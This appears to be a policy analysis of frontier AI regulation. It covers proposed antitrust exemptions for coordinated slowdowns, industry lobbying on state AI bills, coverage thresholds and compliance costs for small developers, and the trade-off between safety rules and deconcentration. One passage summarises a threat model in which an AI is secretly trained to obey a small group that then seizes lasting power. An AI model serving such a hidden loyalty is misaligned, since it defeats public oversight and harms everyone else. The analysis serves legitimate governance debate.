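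Congress has not made such testing mandatory. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic has since drafted a bill based on the idea and taken it to lawmakers. The draft would limit when the government can block a model and would override some state AI laws. Those limits would protect rivals' releases as well as Anthropic's own.

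The next request concerned antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Claiming that such an agreement promotes safety is a doubtful defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

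Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let AI companies work together on security risks. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, presents it mainly as a defense against foreign developers that copy American models by sending them millions of queries. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about such attacks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if the exclusive purpose is to reduce listed security risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

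Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before the delay begins, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that fails this test or is likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The bill has two weaknesses for newcomers. The notice stays secret, so a competitor might not know about an agreement that harmed it. The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts also refers only to information sharing, not to agreements on delay. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, states that all of these stay illegal. A court would probably agree, since companies that fix prices could hardly prove that security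 was their only purpose, but the bill could easily make this explicit.

The bill's supporters look much like Yandle's alliance. Google endorsed it, as did safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the endorsers. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security. Schnabel runs the Law Reform Institute, which also endorsed the bill.

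Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. According to Karpf, it proposes three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's.
- AI developers in democratic countries would commit to a common set of rules.
- The United States and China would coordinate on the development of models.

Amodei also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could agree to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to the essay.

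Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, they may soon apply for jobs at the company, but if the company matches those salaries, they depend on it for income. In the essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to taking in such evaluators whatever its rivals do, and names the nonprofit METR as an example.

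An agreement to slow down can be profitable whatever the reason for it. Suppose two leading developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $6 billion, each saves $4 billion a year and neither falls behind the other. Their lead over other developers would shrink if those developers were free to continue, but not if the slowdown covered them too. Amodei describes an agreement that leaves the other developers free to continue, but the Schiff–Banks bill would permit either kind.

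The Trump administration reacted skeptically to the requested antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson telling an audience that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October, the administration was describing the request as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

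Antitrust specialists mostly doubt that AI companies need an exemption to work together on safety. Most of those consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also finds that current law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

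No antitrust exemption seems to have become law by early December. The Schiff–Banks bill has been before the Senate Judiciary Committee since July, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, but there is no sign that it survived. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. The next Congress may therefore be more willing to regulate AI companies, but no more inclined to trust rules the companies design themselves.

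Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a September report that the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, but it would not answer to a federal agency as FINRA does. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order that would have provided it failed to win enough support inside the administration. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027, and there was no sign of a launch by early December.

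### Which companies fought the earlier bills

A company's actions just before a legislative vote are better evidence of its motives than its statements about them. SB 1047 would have required safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. California's governor vetoed it in 2024. The laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require transparency. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

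| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Trade groups whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, in its final form | Investors at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Andreessen Horowitz; reportedly Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic |

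OpenAI did not formally oppose California's SB 53, but it asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes much of the industry fighting SB 1047, another California bill, as hard as it could, even though the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models.

Federal and California lobbying reports don't divide a company's spending by bill, so nobody can say exactly what the companies spent on these bills. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $720,000 and Cohere $230,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, though it lobbies on many other subjects.

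Far more money has gone into elections. A political committee called Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman's donation was personal, and OpenAI did not fund the committee. Leading the Future opposes state-by-state AI regulation, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into a similar committee in California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The known money against state regulation was several times the money for it.

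OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the most expensive of the bills, which they should have welcomed if they wanted safety rules to keep rivals out. Companies with that aim should also have resisted exemptions for close rivals and preferred rules with high fixed costs to ones that only require paperwork. OpenAI's conduct is especially hard to reconcile with that aim, because Altman had suggested a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, yet the company fought a much milder state bill a year later. It may have expected to get credit for asking for a rule without ever being subject to one, or it may have wanted one national rule instead of many state ones.

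Anthropic's record is more consistent with its stated aims. It supported rules that would bind it when most of its large competitors did not. But the laws it helped to pass probably cost a frontier developer at most a few million dollars a year, which is too little to drive out a competitor. So Anthropic's support for them does not show that it would oppose rules that kept rivals out. On SB 1047, the one expensive bill, Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit penalties where no harm had occurred. Those changes would have made the bill easier for everyone to obey, including Anthropic.

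Investors in startups fought the bills hardest, but this is only limited evidence that they expected the rules to shut their companies out. Most startups fell below the bills' thresholds, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of these investors, also owned shares in OpenAI and xAI, which the bills covered.

### Capture through weak rules

The evidence better fits another kind of capture, in which companies use their influence to keep rules weak. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research, for example through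 funding.

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the experts were describing American policy before the requests of 2026. The study still shows that companies can also serve their own interests by keeping minimum safety requirements low, which the public argument overlooks when it treats every industry-backed rule as a way to keep rivals out. Low requirements leave the market open to newcomers but do little to reduce racing between developers.

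### Judging a rule by its effects

Nobody can observe a company's motive, and knowing it would not settle whether a rule is good. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. DuPont was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes and could expect to gain from limits that hurt them, but the treaty that followed still protected the ozone layer.

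A sincere proposal can also entrench the company that makes it. If Anthropic's security staff believe that only a very expensive program can protect a frontier model's weights, and the law then requires one, the rule harms a smaller rival as much as if Anthropic had designed it to do so.

The same problem could arise in the planned standards body, even if everyone means well. Its founders know best how to test their own models, which they mostly run on their own servers, where they can monitor and withdraw them. They might reasonably write a standard that requires developers to monitor how customers use a model and to withdraw it if something goes wrong, neither of which is possible for a developer that publishes its model's weights.

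## Can safety rules be written so that small developers survive them?

Legislators can protect most small developers by exempting them. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new company that spends over a billion dollars a year on research but earns almost nothing is a harder case. It may be able to build a model as dangerous as those of the leading companies, so exempting it weakens the law's protection. But covering it could keep out one of the few newcomers able to compete with those companies.

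### Who the rules cover

A *coverage threshold* is the size, revenue or computing level above which a rule applies to a developer. The table shows who must meet each rule's full duties.

| Rule | Computing used to train a model | Size of company | Companies with full duties (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue | 5 to 10 |
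| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue | 5 to 10 |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue | 5 to 10 |
| EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | Any | 10 to 20 |
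| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending | 8 to 15 |

The state thresholds match because New York replaced its definition of a large developer with California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois then used the same figures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

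The number of companies covered is uncertain because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list included only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If that list were complete, the state laws would not cover Anthropic or Google. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names both among the companies that the Illinois law probably covers, which is more plausible given how capable their models are.

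The state laws count a developer's revenue from any business, plus the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies under the same control. Meituan earns far more than $500 million from food delivery, so it would face the full duties with its first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A startup controlled by a company like Meituan would too, even if the startup had no revenue.

Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has much less to do than a large developer. Its only duties are to provide the model reports and incident notices, protect whistleblowers, and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risks. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

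The EU's rules have no revenue threshold, so they can apply to much smaller companies. At the 2023 price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could reach the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for about $10 million. The EU's basic duties, which are technical documentation and a copyright policy, start at 10²³ FLOP, or about $100,000 of computing.

### A challenger with little revenue

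Suppose a new developer spends $1.2 billion a year on research and earns $20 million. No larger company controls it. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and offers it in the United States and Europe.

| Rule | Threshold the developer passes | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Computing only | Publish a short report on the model and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Computing only | Publish a similar report and report incidents within 72 hours |
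| SB 315 | Computing only | The same as in New York, with no audit or fee |
| EU AI Act | Computing | Test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, keep it secure, and meet the basic duties |
| Anthropic's proposal | Computing and research spending | Publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, hire an outside evaluator, and run a security program |

The state duties would occupy a few employees at most. In Europe, testing and paperwork would cost about $1.5 million by The Future Society's highest estimate, roughly 0.1% of the developer's research budget. A fine could cost more. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of this developer's revenue is $600,000, so its limit is €15 million, most of its annual revenue.

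The EU has begun to use its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

Anthropic's proposal would probably cost the most because it requires a security program that can withstand both outside attackers and disloyal staff. Compliance would take 4% of the developer's research budget if it cost $50 million a year, and 17% if it cost $200 million, the figure for a law that also requires very strong security.

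Compliance bills of $50 million and $200 million a year are both larger than the developer's revenue, but investors pay for nearly everything it does. If it has raised $3 billion, that money lasts 30 months at its current research spending, ignoring its other costs and income. The smaller bill shortens this by about one month, and the larger by about four. The smaller bill is unlikely to stop a company that could raise $3 billion, but the larger one might determine whether it can afford to train another model.

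If the developer's revenue later rises to $600 million, the state laws' full duties will apply from the following year. A revenue threshold therefore postpones most of the cost until a company has income to pay it.

### What thresholds fail to solve

Postponing the duties also exempts a company that may already be close to the frontier. This matters little under the state laws, which mostly require transparency. AEI considers transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The exemption would matter more under a strict safety floor. If a law required eight weeks of testing but exempted the developer in the example, that developer could release each model eight weeks earlier than an equally advanced company that had to comply. Its rivals would then have a new reason to hurry and to skip any precaution the law did not require. The exemption would therefore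 weaken the floor's direct effect, even though it would help a competitor survive.

Anthropic's research-spending threshold avoids this problem, but it may discourage growth, just as size thresholds led some banks to limit theirs. If compliance cost $200 million a year, the developer in the example would have $1 billion of its $1.2 billion left for research. A company that avoided compliance costs by keeping its budget just below $1 billion would have almost as much. Companies might also split their research among affiliates, unless the law counted affiliates' spending together. AI developers would probably be less willing than banks to stop growing, because a developer that spends less than its rivals soon falls behind.

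Computing thresholds go out of date in two ways. Cheaper chips bring more small companies above the threshold, while better training methods let developers build dangerous models that stay below it. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and none of the three state laws would cover it.

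A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on state bills notes the criticism that thresholds miss smaller models with worrying capabilities. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that small, specialized models could be at least as dangerous as large ones. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another law. A pending Michigan bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, if the developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

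The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes a trade-off in defining frontier AI, where a broad definition burdens harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting regulators update the definition. The EU's AI Office can apply the strictest duties to a particular model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes laws that set a general definition and let an agency write and revise a more technical one. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing its law.

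A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, and Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need one. But developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, so they could not plan for the cost of compliance. Someone would also have to test small companies' models to find out which ones the law covered. SB 53 directs the department to favor definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can check. A computing threshold is easier to apply before training, but a cheap screening test would make a capability threshold more practical.

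Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) would regulate large companies as a whole instead of individual models, as governments often do in finance and insurance. A large developer could not escape such a rule by training its models more efficiently, but a small company with an unusually dangerous model could still fall outside it.

Critics can also object that thresholds leave startups alone only while they are small, and that a startup able to compete with the leaders would need a regulator's permission to continue. That is true of a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act, but none of the state laws require a regulator to approve a model. New York makes large developers file a statement and pay a fee before they operate there, which is closer to registration than to permission.

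Anthropic's proposal would let the government forbid a developer to release further models, but under one suggested safeguard the government could act only on specific violations, not on its own view of the risk. One such violation occurs when the developer or an outside evaluator concludes that there is a significant risk of catastrophe, so a challenger would depend heavily on its evaluator's judgment. The government probably needs some power of this kind if a model could help someone kill many people. Anthropic also suggests holding equally capable models to the same standard, which would protect newcomers better than a promise of lighter treatment.

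### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer can meet nearly every duty that applies before release. It can test its model, publish the results, give an outside evaluator access, and guard the weights until it publishes them. The California, New York and Illinois laws require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, so publishing weights does not conflict with that duty. Under SB 53, letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so an open-weight release requires the same public report as any other.

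An open-weight developer does not control every copy of its model after release, so it cannot add a better safeguard to all of them. CSIS finds that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU still has a similar power, because its AI Office can require a company to withdraw a model from the market. An open-weight developer could stop offering downloads, but existing copies would remain in use. The same limit would apply to Anthropic's suggestion that governments restrict access to released models in extreme cases.

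Incident reporting is possible but less reliable, because a developer may never hear about an accident on somebody else's computer. Legislators could reasonably require the developer to run a public channel for reports and pass on what it learns, without making it responsible for knowing about every accident.

Safeguards pose a problem for open-weight developers that money cannot solve. Anthropic would judge a model's risk with its safeguards active, but users can remove many safeguards from an open-weight model by training it further. An accurate test would have to measure what the model can do without them, so an open-weight model would fail at a lower level of capability than one kept on the developer's own servers. The developer could still sell access to the model and delay publishing the weights until society had better defenses, but it would lose the main advantage of being open.

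Companies that adapt open-weight models mostly escape these rules. SB 53 appears to cover a company only if the company itself used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for training. EU guidance generally treats an adapted model as a new one only if the adaptation took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. These thresholds protect thousands of small companies, but they also leave a gap, because a company might cheaply add a dangerous ability that the original developer never tested for.

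The EU's code of practice gives developers an accepted way to comply with the AI Act. It exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The best open-weight models are so close to the frontier that the same exemption in an American law would spare many smaller companies what may be their largest compliance cost. It would not help a challenger whose model was better than every open-weight one.

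### Lowering the cost instead of exempting the company

Governments can also hold small developers to all the minimum safety requirements but make compliance cheaper for them. Someone still has to pay, and each way of lowering these developers' costs has weaknesses.

**Free government testing** would shift the cost to taxpayers. CSIS reports that the US government's testing center has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which can all afford to pay for tests themselves. The main danger is a long queue. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports how few people work in the EU's evaluation unit. The developer in the example spends $100 million a month on research, so waiting three months for a free test could cost it far more than paying $1.5 million for a prompt one. A law could set a deadline after which the developer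 may hire a private evaluator at public expense. Automated tests would also shorten the queue.

Licensing several evaluators would give developers an alternative to government evaluation. Under SB 315 the developer pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expect few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience. Large developers could hire the best auditors early, while a company that has just crossed the threshold may have only 90 days to hire one.

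If ten developers each need a review every six months and each review takes a team three months, five teams would have to work all year to complete the 20 reviews. If there are many more evaluators than that, they may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund, which could charge small developers less. The EU's code addresses shortages by letting a developer go without an outside evaluator if it cannot find a suitable one, which keeps small companies in business but removes the check.

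**Fees scaled to revenue** make the largest companies pay most of a regulator's costs. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Morrison Foerster and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), New York and Illinois already charge only large developers. Both laws divide the cost "pro rata", which could mean equally or by revenue. If eight developers share a $10 million budget equally, each pays $1.25 million. If they share it by revenue and together earn $400 billion, a company that earns $500 million pays only $12,500. But a regulator that gets most of its money from two or three companies may hesitate to punish them.

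**Duties that grow with a developer's size** would avoid a sudden jump in costs at one threshold. Suppose a law capped required compliance spending at 2% of a developer's research budget. A company spending $100 million on research would pay at most $2 million, and the developer in the example at most $24 million. But small developers can still build dangerous models, and the public would bear the remaining risk. It would make more sense to scale paperwork to company size but base testing and security requirements on what the model can do.

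Sharing a secure computing facility would reduce the cost most likely to drive out a serious challenger. If five developers split the $200 million annual cost of a highly secure facility, each would pay $40 million. But one break-in could expose all five companies' models, and developers may not trust a facility run by a competitor's cloud business. A public facility would avoid that conflict of interest, but taxpayers would pay for it. SB 53 provides for planning one, called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds the work. CalCompute is meant to give researchers and others access to computing power, so it would probably be too small for a company training a frontier model.

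Recognizing another government's tests costs little and saves developers from repeating work. California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for at least some duties, but no binding federal standard exists yet. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any new AI law would have to survive a possible presidential veto.

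President Trump has argued that 50 different sets of state rules would be especially hard on startups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. That may be true of AI laws in general, but the three frontier laws are so similar that a company could mostly follow the strictest one everywhere. Mutual recognition between the United States and Europe would save more but be harder to arrange, since the EU also requires developers to consider risks such as large-scale manipulation. Developers could also choose the most lenient government to test their models, or every country could end up relying on the same faulty test.

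**Required insurance** would make each developer pay for the risk it creates. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the average cost is $10 million a year, and an insurer might charge $15 million to cover its own expenses and the uncertainty. Taking more precautions would lower the premium, so the developer would have a reason to be careful. But $15 million is three quarters of the revenue of the developer in the example, and only 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $65 billion.

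Insurers also have almost no record of AI disasters on which to base prices, so they might refuse to cover newcomers at all. American nuclear law deals with very large losses by requiring each operator to buy a limited private policy and making all operators share the cost above it. AI developers could share losses in the same way, with contributions based on revenue. But the largest companies would then be paying for newcomers' accidents, which would give them a good argument for deciding who may join.

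## Can strict safety rules be combined with policies to spread out AI development?

A government can combine strict safety rules with policies to spread out AI development, but only if new developers can afford to follow the rules. *Deconcentration* policies try to increase the number of independent developers, for example by breaking up large companies or giving small ones better access to computing. Critics fear that more developers would race each other more. A common reply is that a minimum safety standard would hold them all to the same precautions. But if the cost of meeting that standard drives out the newcomers, the market ends up as concentrated as before.

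Some competition policies avoid this conflict. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, includes a bill that would require developers to submit frontier models for testing led by the National Security Agency before release. Another bill would guarantee AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, access to large online platforms. That bill would mainly help companies that build agents, many of which use another company's model and would not need to pay for frontier testing. The conflict arises when a government wants more companies to develop frontier models, which face the strictest safety rules.

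### The case for more developers

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate chips and cloud computing, and some of them also own or fund model developers. A cloud company that sells its own models can charge rival developers more for computing, copy successful products that run on its servers, or make it expensive for customers to leave. Investors may then avoid startups whose products are too similar to a large company's.

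Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that antitrust lawsuits can solve concentration in the AI industry. Courts take one case at a time, usually years after the harm began, and the Supreme Court has made several of the relevant claims hard to win. They prefer setting rules for the market in advance.

Supporters of spreading out AI development also worry about political power. Rich companies lobby on taxes and labor law as well as on AI, and if most people get their information through a few models, the owners of those models can influence public debate. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* adds that a handful of companies could gain control of public infrastructure.

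Concentration in the AI industry varies by layer of the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of that supply chain, reports that three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, which has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,410. The index for organizations that produce frontier models is only about 490, roughly that of a market split equally among twenty companies. This lower figure is compatible with the view that three American companies lead, because it uses a broad definition of the frontier that includes 164 models in 2025, nearly half of them Chinese. Still, the difference between the layers suggests that policies to spread out AI development should start with the cloud.

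The most serious argument for having several developers is that a few people might otherwise control a decisive technology. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. No competitor would push the merged project to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself. Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to obey a small group, which might then be able to seize power permanently. The project's founders could build in checks and balances, but later leaders could remove those checks more easily than they could eliminate a competitor.

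This argument is strongest against having a single developer. Four or five independent companies can already expose one another's misconduct and sell rival systems, so going from five companies to thirty would probably add much less protection than going from one to five.

### The case for fewer

A smaller number of projects may be easier to protect from theft. Forethought points out that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. If three projects each had a 5% chance per year of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 14%. But a single large project would be a more tempting target, and if that tripled its risk to 15%, merging would not reduce the chance of theft. Forethought also thinks the government could secure several projects, or require them to secure themselves.

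Inspection and agreement are also simpler with fewer companies. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how far to push AI beyond the level that safety research can handle. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Each may hold back because it expects that racing would lead the other to race too. In the model, restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, when safety research advances faster and when the companies care more about future profits. With thirty companies, each would have 29 others to watch, but a two-company model can't be used to estimate how much harder that would make restraint.

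*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. This is close to the opposite of spreading out AI development. The three economists also see a benefit in adding a public project that puts safety first, because private companies might respond by slowing down.

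*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, recommending a joint project of the United States and its allies that might eventually carry out all the largest training runs. It concedes that this would concentrate power by reducing the number of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, but argues that rising costs may leave frontier training to very few organizations anyway.

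Forethought doubts that a merger would calm the race with China. Pooling American computing could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to stop. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but Forethought is very uncertain about this.

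That guess depends partly on minimum safety standards, because the case for several developers is weaker without effective ones. Forethought thinks regulation could probably limit racing among several Western projects, and it lists the failure of such regulation among the main reasons its view could be wrong.

A government could also spread access to AI without adding frontier developers. Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The company might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Buyers could build competing products without paying for a frontier training run, and most would probably avoid the duties that come with one. But they would still depend on the leader for their next model.

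### What separation does to the compliance bill

*Structural separation* bars a company from owning several layers of an industry, such as chips, cloud and models. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so they had less reason to favor their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from AI models for the same reason. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) also includes separation in its blueprint for federal law. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* describes other versions, such as barring chip designers from investing in AI developers.

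Separating cloud businesses from AI model development would not immediately add a developer. If Google had to sell its cloud business, it would still be one developer. Amazon and Microsoft might close their model businesses instead of selling them, which would leave fewer developers. Supporters expect the benefit to come later, from newcomers that can buy computing on fair terms.

Close ties to a cloud company can also help a developer compete. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. According to Tech Monitor, the developers received discounted computing but had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The deals made OpenAI and Anthropic dependent on their partners, but also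 helped fund what are now two of the three leading developers.

Suppose a developer can raise $2.6 billion a year. It spends $0.5 billion on staff and $1.5 billion on computing, which it buys from its cloud partner at a 25% discount. If a separation rule ends the partnership, the same computing would cost $2 billion. A strict safety floor would cost another $0.2 billion a year, mostly for security.

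| | Developer keeps its cloud partner | Developer loses its cloud partner |
|---|---|---|
| No strict floor | $600 million left | $100 million left |
| Strict floor | $400 million left | $100 million short |

The developer survives either policy alone but not both together. The real effect could be worse, because a rich parent company can also support a developer while it waits for a regulator's decision. After separation, this developer spends more than $600 million every three months and would have to raise that money from outside investors.

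Being poorer may also change how careful a developer is. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources makes a catastrophe less likely if there are few companies, but more likely if there are many. Separation that leaves developers poorer could therefore increase the danger when there are few companies and reduce it when there are many. Nobody knows at what number of real AI companies the effect would reverse.

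A newcomer with no cloud partner already pays the full $2 billion for computing, so it would lose nothing from separation. If cloud companies had to offer everyone better terms and its price fell by 10%, it would save $200 million, enough to pay for the strict floor. A 25% cut would save $500 million. Cheaper computing could easily help such a company more than relief from compliance costs.

Narechania and Sitaraman describe equal-access rules as an alternative to separation. A cloud company could keep its model business but would have to treat outside developers as well as it treats its own. However, the price a company charges itself is only an entry in its accounts, so it could raise that price to the $2 billion it charges a newcomer and appear to treat everyone equally without saving the newcomer anything. Regulators might therefore need to set prices, which is much harder than checking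 whether one company owns two businesses. Separation is easier to enforce, but equal access is less likely to weaken existing developers.

### Four combinations

The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can be used to compare the effects of safety rules and of adding developers. Each developer divides its computing among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Finishing sooner improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them. Gan assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe with three racing developers and calculates how other conditions would change it. The risk is 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five. With three developers, the risk falls to about 54% if each must use 25% of its computing for safety research instead of 5%. The extra safety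 research lowers the risk even though the developers also race faster, raising the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 75%.

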